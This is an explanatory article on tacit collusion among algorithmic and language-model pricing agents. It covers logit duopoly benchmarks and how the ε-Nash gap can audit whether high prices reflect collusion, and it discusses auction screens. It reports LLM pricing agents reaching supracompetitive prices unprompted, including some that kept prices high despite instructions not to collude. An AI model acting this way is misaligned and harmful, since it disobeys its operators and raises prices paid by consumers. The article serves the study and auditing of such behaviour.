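# The ε-Nash gap as a test for tacit collusion among AI pricing agents

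## What is tacit collusion between pricing algorithms?

Competing firms collude tacitly when they keep their prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing to do so. Each firm sets its prices expecting its rivals to respond. Economists have generally thought this hard for human managers, especially in markets with more than two sellers. The spread of pricing algorithms (software that sets a seller's prices, often learning from past sales which prices earn the most) has reopened the question of how hard tacit collusion is.

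Pricing algorithms are common. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports that by 2015 they helped to set prices for roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. The article also describes a study of German petrol stations. In local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software, while local monopolists' prices did not change. This suggests that the software softened competition, but doesn't show how. Competition law mostly targets agreements, and if two algorithms can arrive at high prices by themselves, a competition authority will find no meeting or message to use as evidence of one.

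The ε-Nash gap, the most that any one firm could gain by changing its own strategy while its rivals keep theirs, is one candidate test. Judging it requires knowing what tacit collusion between pricing algorithms looks like, and most of what researchers know about that comes from a single simulated market.

### The standard duopoly

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, chose a market with two firms that sell similar but not identical products. In every period both firms set a price at the same time, and customers then choose between product 1, product 2 and buying nothing. A standard formula known as logit demand gives the share of customers who buy from firm i:

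qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here pᵢ is the firm's price, aᵢ is the quality of its product and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different customers find the two products. As μ approaches zero, a firm that undercuts its rival even slightly takes all of the rival's customers. In the baseline, both products have quality 2, each unit costs 1 to make, μ is 0.25 and a₀ is 0. A firm's profit for the period is (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ.

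Economists call a single period, considered without past or future periods, the stage game. A firm that raises its price slightly earns more per sale but loses some customers, and with this demand formula the two effects balance where p = 1 + μ/(1 − q). When both firms satisfy that condition, neither can gain by changing its own price. This happens at the Nash price, about 1.473, which is the competitive benchmark. A single owner of both firms would set a higher price, because a customer who switches from one product to the other still buys from the same owner. The owner's condition is p = 1 + μ/(1 − 2q), which gives a monopoly price of about 1.925.

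| | Price | Share of customers per firm | Profit per firm | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.473 | 47% | 0.223 | 6% |
| Monopoly | 1.925 | 36% | 0.337 | 27% |

Both firms would prefer the second row. But if one charges the monopoly price of 1.925, the other earns more in that period by charging less, so charging the monopoly price is not a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

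Researchers use a collusion index to measure how far a pair of agents has moved from the Nash outcome, where the index is 0, to the monopoly outcome, where it is 1. Calvano and colleagues compute it from profits, as (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit). Other papers use prices in the same formula. The two versions give different numbers for the same behaviour because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and is nearly flat close to the monopoly price. In an example from *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026), both firms charge the price halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, which gives a price index of 0.5 and a profit index of 0.70.

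### Agents that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues' agents used Q-learning, an old and simple machine-learning method. Each agent chose among 15 prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, which gave 225 possible situations, or states. The agent kept a table with one number for each price in each state, 3,375 in all. Each number was its current estimate of the total present and future profit from charging that price in that state.

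Suppose both firms charged 1.78 last period. The agent goes to the row of its table for that pair of prices, picks the price with the highest entry, and earns some profit. It then moves that entry part of the way (15% in the main experiment) towards the profit it earned plus δ times the highest entry in the row for the new pair of prices. The discount factor δ, here 0.95, is the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's. The agent sometimes picks a price at random instead, so that it can learn about the rest of the table. It always does this at the start, but the probability falls over time and is below 2% after a million periods in the main experiment. The agent never receives the demand formula or any instructions about its rival.

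Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning settings and stopped a session once the agents' preferred prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. This usually took between 400,000 and several million periods. The agents' profits ended up well above the competitive level. The index, measured in profits, was about 0.85 in the main experiment and between 0.70 and 0.90 across all settings. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

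The paper became famous because it also tested how trained agents respond when one undercuts the other. The experimenters took a trained pair and forced one agent, for a single period, to charge the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. Both agents then went back to their learned rules. The rival cut its price by about 13% in the next period, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The agent forced to undercut lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and the undercut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish. Results from settings where punishment could not work supported this conclusion. When δ fell to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the profit index dropped to 0.16, not far above the 0.12 that the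 coarse price grid can produce by itself. Agents without any memory also priced close to the competitive level.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the basic results. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market and found an average price index of 0.668. This corresponds to a price of about 1.775, which would give a profit index of about 0.86 if both firms charged it, close to the earlier 0.85. They then froze the agents' policies, switching off learning and exploration, and repeated the forced undercut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006.

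They dispute the interpretation, however. When they forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival's price dropped much as it had after a price cut in 960 of the pairs. A rule that responds to a price increase as it does to a cut may still discourage undercutting, but one would not expect this response from a rule whose function is to discourage it. The high prices and the drop and recovery are well established, but it is not established that the prospect of the drop keeps prices high.

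### Agents built on language models

For some time, Q-learning's slowness was a good reason to doubt that such collusion would happen in real markets, since few firms would let an agent misprice their goods for several hundred thousand periods. Agents built on large language models do not have this problem. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests such agents in the same duopoly. In each period, a program sends the model a prompt containing an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the unit cost, a price ceiling, and up to 100 periods of history covering both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profits. The prompt also includes two text files, PLANS and INSIGHTS, which the model wrote in the previous period. The model replies with its reasoning, new versions of the two files and a price. The model does not change during the run,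 so whatever the agent learns about the market has to be in the history or in those files.

Pairs of these agents reached supracompetitive prices within runs of only 300 periods, although the prompt did not suggest colluding. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, or about 0.70 on the price index, but the average profit was 0.272, or only 0.43 on the profit index. If both firms had charged 1.79 throughout, the profit index would have been almost 0.9, so prices must have differed considerably between the two firms or from run to run. Reports that give a collusion index for such agents should therefore specify whether it is based on prices or profits.

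Later work found high prices in more settings. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents based on DeepSeek-R1 tended towards high prices even when the prompt told them not to collude. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), language-model agents deployed in certain ways kept prices high even when the two products were identical and the cheaper seller took the whole market.

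The evidence is less consistent on whether these agents respond to the future as the theory of collusion predicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents whose prompts set δ at 0.95 settled about 22% above the competitive price of 1.47, and agents with δ at 0 settled at the competitive price. Fish and colleagues used a milder instruction, telling agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. It made no visible difference. The average price was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it. The wording may have been too weak, but a prompt is also a less reliable control than a parameter in a learning rule.

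### Two meanings of "collusion"

Whether all these agents colluded depends on the definition of collusion. Fish and colleagues use a broad definition based only on the outcome. They say algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. Bichler and colleagues use nearly the same definition.

The narrower definition is based on conduct. Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019) reserves the word "collusion" for firms whose strategies contain a reward-punishment scheme. In a simple version, each firm charges the high price as long as every firm has done so, but switches permanently to the competitive price once any firm charges less. A firm facing such rivals can still win extra sales today by undercutting them, but its profits will be low afterwards. If it cares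 enough about the future, it keeps its price high. Harrington defines collusion as this link between what a firm does now and what its rivals do next, and treats the high price as a result of it.

A 2008 experiment shows that the same behavior can count as collusion under one definition but not another. Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had Q-learning agents compete by choosing how much to produce, where producing less means a higher price. According to Calvano and colleagues, some of these agents had no memory of past actions and were designed to maximize only current profit, so they could neither punish rivals nor be deterred by punishment. Yet they restricted output even more than agents that had memory and took future profit into account. This was collusion under the outcome definition but not under Harrington's, and Calvano and colleagues suspect that the agents had simply failed to learn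 what was most profitable for them.

Such a failure could arise if the algorithms happen to try out prices in step with each other. Bichler and colleagues describe experiments by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which simple learning algorithms sometimes did this. If both firms price high together and low together, each finds that it earns more at high prices, and neither finds out what it would earn by pricing low alone. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also gives theoretical conditions under which Q-learning agents end up in "naive collusion", charging the high price whatever the other has just done. These agents would not retaliate if a competitor undercut them.

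The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Eschenbaum and Meylahn examined all 101 equilibria of a version of the duopoly with only three prices. In 28 of them, play mostly ends at the competitive price, so the index is zero, yet 27 of those 28 contain a scheme of Harrington's kind. The high price would last if both firms started there, but a single departure from it lowers prices permanently, and an observer who arrived afterward would see only competition.

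*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) treats collusion as one kind of high algorithmic pricing, which seems a sensible way to keep both ideas. Customers pay the same either way, but the remedy is likely to differ. An agent that has overlooked a profitable price cut may find it after more training, or lose business to a new competitor that does. A working reward-punishment scheme, however, gives every firm in it a reason to keep following it.

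An auditor therefore must distinguish three situations. In a competitive market, prices are near 1.473 and no firm can earn more by changing its own price. When strategy sustains collusion, prices are high, and a firm that undercut its rivals would lose more through retaliation than it gained. When the agents have learned poorly, prices may be just as high, but a firm could earn more by undercutting and has not discovered this. The collusion index cannot distinguish the last two situations. It is also hard to compute outside a simulation, since it requires the market's Nash and monopoly prices.

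The amount a firm would gain by departing from its present behaviour seems a better thing to measure. It bears directly on why the firm does not cut its price, and because it is an amount of money, nobody has to establish what an algorithm intended. It can also be measured by experiment when software sets the price. An auditor can copy a trained agent, freeze it and confront it with any price, as Calvano and colleagues did with their forced undercut, which is not possible with a human manager. The measure is also tied to the competitive benchmark, since the Nash price is by definition the price at which neither firm can gain by moving. At any other pair of prices in the standard duopoly, at least one firm could earn more in that period by charging something else.

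## What does the ε-Nash gap measure, and how is it computed?

The ε-Nash gap puts a number on how much more that firm could earn. The definition starts from a firm's best response, the strategy that earns it the most given what its rivals are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every firm is already playing a best response. An ε-equilibrium is a looser idea. Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, define it as a situation in which each player's payoff is within ε of what a best response would give. The gap is the smallest ε for which a given set of strategies passes:

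gap(s) = maxᵢ [ max over sᵢ′ of uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s) ]

Here s lists every player's strategy, s₋ᵢ is the same list without player i's strategy, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. The bracket is what player i would gain by switching to its best response, and the outer maximum is the largest such gain across players. The gap is never negative, because a player can always keep its current strategy, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

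An ε means little unless one knows the size of the payoffs. Pradelski and Tarbush mention matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other if they differ. If the loser pays the winner 1, the loser could have gained 2 by showing the other side, turning −1 into +1. Each outcome is therefore an ε-equilibrium exactly when ε is at least 2. If they play for 100, the threshold rises to 200, although the game is otherwise the same. Studies of pricing agents therefore mostly report the gap relative to some level of profit.

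### One period at the monopoly price

Suppose both firms in the standard duopoly charge the monopoly price of 1.925, and consider a single period. Each earns 0.337. If firm 2 stays where it is, firm 1's share of customers at a price p is

q = e / (e + 2.35), where e = exp((2 − p)/0.25)

The 2.35 is the sum of firm 2's term in the demand formula, 1.35, and the 1 that represents buying nothing. Firm 1 wants to maximize its profit, (p − 1) × q. The table shows this profit at several prices. These figures and those in the later examples on the same duopoly are original calculations from the demand formula, not published results.

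| Firm 1's price | Firm 1's share | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 (no change) | 36% | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.800 | 49% | 0.389 | 0.273 |
| 1.662 (best reply) | 62% | 0.412 | 0.201 |
| 1.500 | 76% | 0.379 | 0.128 |
| 1.473 (Nash price) | 78% | 0.368 | 0.118 |

When firm 2 charges 1.925, firm 1's best reply satisfies the same condition as at the Nash price, p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − q). It raises firm 1's profit by 0.074, or 22%. Firm 2 could gain as much by undercutting firm 1, so the one-period gap at the monopoly price is 0.074. The coarse price grid makes almost no difference here, because one of the 15 prices available to Calvano and colleagues' agents is 1.660, which is close to the best reply.

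### The maximum, the sum and "exploitability"

Much of the machine-learning literature adds up the players' gains instead of taking the largest. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, calls this sum NashConv. For two-player games in which the payoffs always add up to the same total, it uses "exploitability" for NashConv divided by the number of players. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) uses the same word for the largest gain. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) defines the "Nash gap" as a sum but states that an equilibrium with tolerance α has a gap of at most α. That limit holds for the largest gain, but with n players the sum can be as large as n × α.

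The maximum and the sum are zero at the same points, but they can rank other points differently. When both firms charge 1.925, the maximum is 0.074 and the sum is 0.148. If firm 2 then moves to its best reply of 1.662 while firm 1 stays at 1.925, firm 2 has nothing left to gain, but firm 1 could gain 0.104 by cutting its price to about 1.555. Both measures are now 0.104, so the maximum has risen and the sum has fallen.

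For an audit, the maximum seems the better choice, because high prices are vulnerable as soon as one firm can profit by deviating from them. The sum also grows with the number of firms, even if no firm's incentive changes. Its main advantage is that it is smoother, which helps an algorithm search for an equilibrium. When Ganzfried's algorithm minimised the sum in a small three-player poker game, it ended with a maximum gain of 0.0016, against 0.0236 when it minimised the maximum. This advantage matters less to an auditor, who only has to measure the gap.

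The word "exploitability" can also mislead. It comes from two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so the best response to a policy is also the response that hurts it most. This doesn't hold in pricing, which isn't zero-sum. In the table, firm 1's best reply raises its own profit by 0.074 and lowers firm 2's by 0.137, but firm 1 could hurt firm 2 more by charging even less. The gap measures what a firm is failing to earn and is a poor guide to how much a rival could hurt it.

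### Which game, which deviations, which starting point

A strategy is a price in a single-period market, but in a repeated market it is a rule that gives a price after any history. The size of the gap depends on which changes to that rule the calculation allows.

The one-period gap holds the rival's price fixed, while the repeated-game gap holds the rival's pricing rule fixed, so the rival's price can react. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, also discusses a "meta-game", described by den Boer and colleagues, in which each firm chooses a pricing algorithm. The gap in the meta-game is what a firm would gain by installing different software while its rival's software goes on learning. This gap could be large even if the repeated-game gap is small, because an algorithm may be easy to exploit while it is still learning and hard to beat once it has finished. Measuring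 it requires a new training run for every candidate algorithm. Frick takes the choice of algorithm as given and tests frozen policies, as does the rest of this section.

The next choice is how much freedom to give the deviating firm. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the firm has very little, since its agent is forced to undercut for one period and then returns to its learned rule. At the other extreme, the firm may adopt any rule.

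A constructed example shows how far apart the answers can be. Firm 1 always charges 1.925. Firm 2 does too, except that if firm 1 undercuts it, firm 2 charges 1.662 in the next period and then returns to 1.925 whatever firm 1 has done in the meantime. Suppose firm 1 cuts its price to 1.662 for one period and then returns to 1.925. It gains 0.074 at first, but in the next period it earns 0.201 instead of 0.337 because firm 2 is charging 1.662. With δ at 0.95, firm 1 loses 0.056 overall, or 0.8% of its discounted profit, so undercutting appears unprofitable.

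But a firm that understood the rule would charge 1.555 while firm 2 was at 1.662, earning 0.305, instead of going back to 1.925. It would then undercut again as soon as firm 2 returned to 1.925. Repeating this cycle forever earns 6.6% more than never undercutting, so the single undercut fails only because firm 1 responds badly to the retaliation.

Measuring different gains may explain much of an apparent conflict in the literature. Calvano and colleagues report an average "Q-loss" of 0.2%, the percentage of discounted profit that an agent forgoes by not choosing the best price against its rival's final policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret this as the gain from changing one price and then continuing with the agent's own rule. They instead compute the gain from switching to the best possible rule, which averages 17.5% for similar agents. Calvano and colleagues' description is ambiguous,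 because they mention best responses but also say that the values come from a system of linear equations. That fits valuing an agent's existing rule better than optimising over all rules, which would put a maximum into the equations and make them non-linear.

If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's interpretation is right, the two figures are compatible. In dynamic programming, a rule is optimal if no one-step change improves it in *any* state. The 0.2% covers only the states the agents reach when both follow their rules. A deviation leads to other states, where an agent's own rule may be much worse, and across all 225 states the average Q-loss is 1.8%. Small one-step gains can also add up. With δ at 0.95, a gain available in every period is worth up to 20 times the same gain taken once, so if a 1.8% gain were available in every state, the total could reach about 36%.

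Even with a single undercut, the result can depend on the size of the cut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copy a running market between two language-model agents, force one agent to deviate in the copy, and compare its profits with those in the original. Some of their trained agents, playing against their own copies, gained from cuts of up to 5% but lost from cuts of 20%. A test using only the large cut would have found no profitable deviation for these agents. Frick instead varied the length of the undercut, and 83% of the deviations that were unprofitable for one period were still unprofitable when repeated for five. Allowing more kinds of deviation can raise the gap but never lower it, because the gap is the largest gain from any deviation allowed.

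The gap also depends on the starting state. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, call a set of policies an ε-stationary Nash equilibrium only if no player can gain more than ε from any starting state, while Nika and colleagues measure their gap from one given state. An auditor who wants to know why a firm isn't cutting its price today should start from the states the agents visit. Starting from every state is a stricter test, because it also checks whether a firm would want to carry out its retaliation once a rival had undercut it. Economists call this requirement subgame perfection. Calvano and colleagues' agents almost never met it, although in about half the sessions both agents were playing best responses in the states they visited.

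### Computing the repeated-game gap exactly

An auditor can compute the best response exactly for agents like those in Calvano and colleagues' study, because these agents distinguish only 15 × 15 = 225 states, one for each pair of last-period prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used this to treat the deviating firm's choice as an ordinary decision problem. The calculation has five steps.

1. Freeze the rival's policy. It is now a table that gives the rival's next price, r(s), in each state s.
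2. Work out what each choice leads to. If the deviating firm charges p in state s, it earns the profit from the prices p and r(s), and the next state is the pair (p, r(s)).
3. Value the firm's present policy. Starting from s, follow both agents' tables forward and add up the firm's profits, multiplying each by δ once for every period that has passed. Call the total V(s).
4. Find the value of the best possible policy, V\*(s), which satisfies V\*(s) = max over p of [profit(p, r(s)) + δ × V\*(p, r(s))]. To solve this, begin with a guess of zero for every state. Work out the right-hand side for all 225 states and 15 prices, put the results in place of the guesses, and repeat.
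5. Subtract V(s) from V\*(s) at the state where the agents have settled. Then swap the agents' roles, repeat the calculation, and take the larger gain.

The fourth step is dynamic programming. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most δ, so with δ at 0.95, 300 rounds reduce the error to less than a millionth of its original size. Each round takes little computation because there are only 3,375 combinations of state and price. The deviating firm would gain nothing from a longer memory, because its rival's next price depends only on the current state.

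Many pairs of agents settle into a cycle of prices instead of constant prices. The gain then depends on where in the cycle the deviation starts, so an auditor has to report either the largest gain or an average over the cycle.

The computed gap is exact only for the market that supplies the profits in step 2. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains game-playing agents using a learned model of the game but measures NashConv on the true game. A pricing auditor can do the same in a simulation. If the auditor uses an estimated demand curve, even an exact calculation gives the gap for the estimated market, which may differ from the gap in the real one.

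### When the best response has to be learned

The behavior of a language model that reads 100 periods of history can't be listed in a table of 225 rows. Frick's neural agents are easier to handle because they react only to the last pair of prices. They set continuous prices, but a fine price grid should come close to the exact answer. A grid stops being practical when agents react to long histories.

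The usual alternative is to train an opponent. Once one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so standard learning methods can look for the best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach. *NashPG* (2025) uses exact dynamic programming in small games and, in larger ones, trains an "exploiter" from scratch against the fixed policy.

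Training an exploiter gives only a lower bound on the gap. The gap is the most an agent could gain by switching to any other strategy, and the exploiter is just one of those strategies. If an exploiter gains 5%, the gap is at least 5%. If it gains nothing, the gap may be zero or the training may have failed. A weak search therefore makes agents look closer to equilibrium than they are.

The shortfall can be large even against simple opponents. Timbers and colleagues tested their method on policies whose exact NashConv they knew. Against random play in a small poker game, a version that stored its values in a table found 99.6% of the NashConv, but a neural-network version found only 86%. In a much larger poker game, the learned exploiter found 99% against random play but only 69% against an opponent that called every bet. A hand-designed poker heuristic found only 65% against random play but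 99% against the opponent that called every bet. An auditor would be sensible to run several different searches and keep the largest gain.

The bound also applies to expected profit, which an auditor has to estimate if the agents behave randomly. If the auditor tries many exploiters and reports the best score, that score will be partly luck. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the exploiter on one set of runs and measuring its gain on new ones. Tran and Yu reduce the noise by giving the original market and its copy the same random seeds. When neither market contained a deviation, the two agreed in 94–98% of model calls on Tran and Yu's own servers, but in only 23–45% of calls through OpenAI's interface.

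What to freeze is also less obvious with language-model agents. Fish and colleagues' agents write notes to themselves that influence later prices. The auditor should hold the model and its instructions fixed but let the agent keep writing notes, because the notes would affect how it reacts to an undercut. Tran and Yu's copied markets work this way.

### How discounting changes the number

In the simplest undercut, a firm lowers its price from 1.925 to 1.662 for one period and then returns to 1.925. If the rival never reacts, the firm earns an extra profit of 0.074. The percentage gain depends on the denominator.

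| Gain as a share of | Size |
|---|---|
| the firm's own profit in one period | 22% |
| one period's Nash profit (Tran and Yu's unit) | 33% |
| all present and future profit, with δ = 0.95 | 1.1% |
| total profit over 100 periods, without discounting | 0.22% |

With δ at 0.95, a constant stream of profit is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times one period's profit, so the firm's discounted profit is 6.75, and 0.074 is 1.1% of that. Despite this small figure, the firm is far from its best response. The rival in this example doesn't respond at all, so by staying at 1.662 the firm would earn 22% more in every period, and therefore 22% more discounted profit. An auditor who tested only single undercuts, with a tolerance of 2% of discounted profit, would pass two agents that ignored each other.

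Frequent price changes make this worse. Frick points out that if a period lasts half an hour, even a δ of 0.99 makes profit a year away worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of profit today, so a realistic δ must be much closer to 1. At 0.999, the same undercut would gain 0.022% of discounted profit. Similar care is needed with Frick's own results, which are averages over 100 periods. Where undercutting paid, the gain was typically hundredths of a percent, but an average gain of 0.02% is equivalent to 2% of one period's profit. One period's profit is therefore a clearer unit for measuring the gain from a single undercut.

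An early use of ε-equilibrium in the theory of collusion relies on the same arithmetic. In standard theory, firms can't sustain collusion in a market that will close on a known date. Each firm has a reason to undercut in the last period and, expecting this, in the period before, and so on back to the start. Roy Radner's 1980 paper *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (reprinted 2009) showed that collusion can survive if firms are satisfied with profits close to those from their best responses. Suppose the standard duopoly lasts 100 periods, and both firms charge the monopoly price throughout but would switch permanently to the Nash price after any undercut. Either firm's best deviation is to undercut in the final period, which adds 0.22% to its total profit. With a tolerance of 0.5% of total profit, this cartel is an ε-equilibrium.

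## Does a large one-period gap reveal collusion?

The one-period gap is the easiest version of the gap to measure. An auditor needs the firms' current prices, their costs and the demand they face, but doesn't have to know how a rival's software reacts to anything. The case for treating a large gap as a sign of collusion is a short argument about forgone undercutting:

1. A competing firm makes any price cut that would raise its current profit.
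2. This firm is passing up such a cut.
3. Therefore, something other than current profit is holding its price up.

To get from there to collusion, the auditor must also show that the "something" is the way rivals would react.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, count a firm as competitive if its price maximizes its current-period profit given what the other firms are doing. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, start from the same idea when they require any test to satisfy the condition that "optimizing is not collusion". But a real firm can fail this standard without colluding. It may not know that a price cut would raise its current profit, or it may care about how today's sales affect its future profit.

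The second premise depends on measurement and fails if, for example, the firm's costs are higher than the auditor believes. If both premises hold, the conclusion follows, but it is modest. Chassang and Ortner warn that non-competitive behaviour in their sense is not necessarily collusive, since firms that have wrong beliefs about their rivals or make mistakes also fail to play a best response.

Sometimes there is separate evidence for the missing last step. In *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues studied what happened when a Japanese ministry began to score bids partly on subjective quality. Winning bids fell in ways that competition could not explain. Their estimates suggest that the cartel's members had been close to the point where undercutting would be profitable, and that only the future value of the cartel held them back. That inference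 relies on a model of how the cartel worked, which a one-period gap does not provide.

### Forgone profits in procurement auctions

The best applied case for the argument also comes from Japanese public works. *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) analyses about 7,100 auctions held by cities and 78,000 held by the national ministry. Construction firms submit sealed bids, and the lowest bidder wins the contract at the price it bid.

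Oddly, very few losing bids were just above the winning bid, so winners could often have asked for slightly more and still won, yet many losing bids were within about 2% of winning. In the city auctions, bidding 2% less would have raised a firm's average chance of winning from 16% to 57%, and in the national auctions from 11% to 33%. Chassang and colleagues therefore considered three changes to each bid: a cut of 2%, a cut just large enough to break a tie, and an increase of about 0.1%. A firm that is not colluding should not expect to gain from any of them.

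An investigator can't see what a firm expected when it bid, and the firm may have had good reason to think that a lower bid would not help in that auction. Chassang and colleagues get round this by averaging over many auctions. A firm can misjudge its chances in any one auction, but its errors cancel over many if it sees the results afterwards and has no systematic bias. Its average estimate of the chance that a bid 2% lower would win must then be close to the share of auctions that such a bid would have won, which the investigator can count from the published bids. The investigator has to select the auctions using only information that the firm had when it bid. For example, the investigator could use all the auctions in which a firm bid above 90% of a published reserve price (the most the buyer will pay), but could not select the auctions the firm won, because it did not know in advance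 that it would win them.

Costs are also hidden, so the investigator assumes limits on the markup of bids over costs. Within those limits, a computer searches for the costs and beliefs that make as many bids as possible best responses. The beliefs must still be correct on average. The result is an upper limit on the share of bids that could have been competitive.

The test is stronger when it considers both a price cut and a price increase. A high cost can explain why a firm didn't cut its bid, because winning more often is worth little when the margin is thin. But the higher its cost, the less the firm loses by missing a contract, and the more willing it should have been to raise its bid. Bids in the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, illustrate this. A 2% cut would have raised a firm's chance of winning there from 22.6% to 66.2%, while a 0.08% increase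 would have cost it almost nothing. For example, a firm that bids 100 for a job that costs it 95 has an expected profit of 22.6% of 5, or 1.13. A bid of 98 would raise this to 66.2% of 3, or 1.99. If the job costs 98, however, the lower bid earns nothing.

Using the increase alone, Chassang and colleagues found that at most 87% of the Tsuchiura bids could have been competitive. With all three changes and a minimum markup of 2.5%, the limit fell to 40%, although the 2% cut alone rules out nothing at that markup. Among the 30 most active firms in each set of auctions, the limit was below 100% for 18 firms in the city auctions and 24 in the national ones, and the lowest limit for any firm was 71%.

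Chassang and colleagues compared their results with other signs of collusion. Japan's competition authority had investigated several bidding rings in the national auctions. In the three industries with enough data, the upper limit on the share of competitive bids was higher after the investigation began than before. In the city auctions, the limit was lower for bids close to the reserve price, where a cartel's bids would be expected. The before-and-after comparison is somewhat sensitive to how the test is set up. At a less demanding confidence level, the firms that built floodgates still seemed to be bidding non-competitively after the investigation, but this result disappeared when the test used a bid increase of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

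Even so, Chassang and colleagues do not conclude that a firm that fails their test is colluding. They consider whether the firms were playing an ε-equilibrium, making only small errors, but find this unsatisfactory because the gains from lower bids were not small and the firms had many chances to learn about them. Random errors would also have filled the empty space just above the winning bid. They also don't think capacity limits or learning on the job explain the pattern. Limited capacity raises the true cost of winning a contract, which makes higher bids more attractive, while learning from each job lowers that cost and makes lower bids more attractive. Each explanation therefore accounts for one half of the pattern but makes the other half harder to explain.

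Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2021) use a more direct check in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*. They compare firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. If the bidding is competitive, winning a near tie is almost a matter of luck, so the two groups should have about the same amount of work already on their books. A consistent difference suggests that the firms arranged whose turn it was.

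Chassang and colleagues therefore treat the test as a starting point for an investigation. *Detecting Cartels* (Harrington, 2004) makes the same distinction between screening, which picks out suspicious markets, and verification, which tries to exclude every competitive explanation. Screening can be valuable on its own. According to Chassang and colleagues, the Swiss competition authority opened an investigation partly because of a simpler screen, which compares the distance between the two lowest bids with the spread of the losing bids, and sanctioned eight firms. However, when Chassang and colleagues applied that screen to their 60 most active firms, its results were essentially uncorrelated with those of their own test. They suggest this is because the Swiss screen picks up only the profits that firms forgo by not bidding higher.

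In an appendix, Chassang and colleagues also express their test in money. They calculate a lower limit on the average one-period gap per auction, which they call the "deviation temptation", and propose using it to decide whether an expensive investigation is worthwhile. If the firms are colluding, it also gives a rough idea of the cartel's value, since its members will resist the temptation only if they expect at least as much in future profits.

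A firm that passes such a test may still be colluding. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (2023), Kawai and Nakabayashi used a version of the near-tie test to identify 242 firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition. They sent a random subset of these firms a letter explaining the test and its result. In the 2023 version of the paper, the test no longer rejected competition for these firms afterwards; in the 2024 version, it was "less able to reject" it. But the level of bids did not change significantly, and a larger proportion of bidders submitted bids above the reserve price, which cannot win. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms had hidden the evidence and continued to collude. But *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows theoretically that if competitive firms always pass a test, using it does not create new opportunities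 to collude, even when cartels adapt to it.

### How poorly the gap tracks harm

A small price cut matters so much in these auctions because the lowest bidder gets the whole contract. Most pricing agents sell in markets where customers respond more gradually. If both firms in the standard duopoly charge 1.80, a firm that cuts its price by 2% sells only 9% more and raises its profit by less than 4%. A gap of that size is easier to miss, even though the firms are earning most of what a monopolist would.

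The table, another original calculation from the demand formula, shows how the one-period gap grows as both firms raise their prices together.

| Price charged by both firms | Profit index | One-period gap, as a share of a firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash price) | 0% | 0% |
| 1.50 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.60 | 43% | 1.9% |
| 1.70 | 71% | 5.7% |
| 1.80 | 91% | 11% |
| 1.925 (monopoly price) | 100% | 22% |

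When both firms charge 1.60, either one could gain most by cutting its price to about 1.528, which would raise its profit from 0.2725 to 0.2777, or by about 2%. An auditor with a tolerance of 2% of current profit would pass both firms, even though they earn about 43% of the extra profit that full monopoly would bring over competition, and customers pay almost 9% more than the competitive price.

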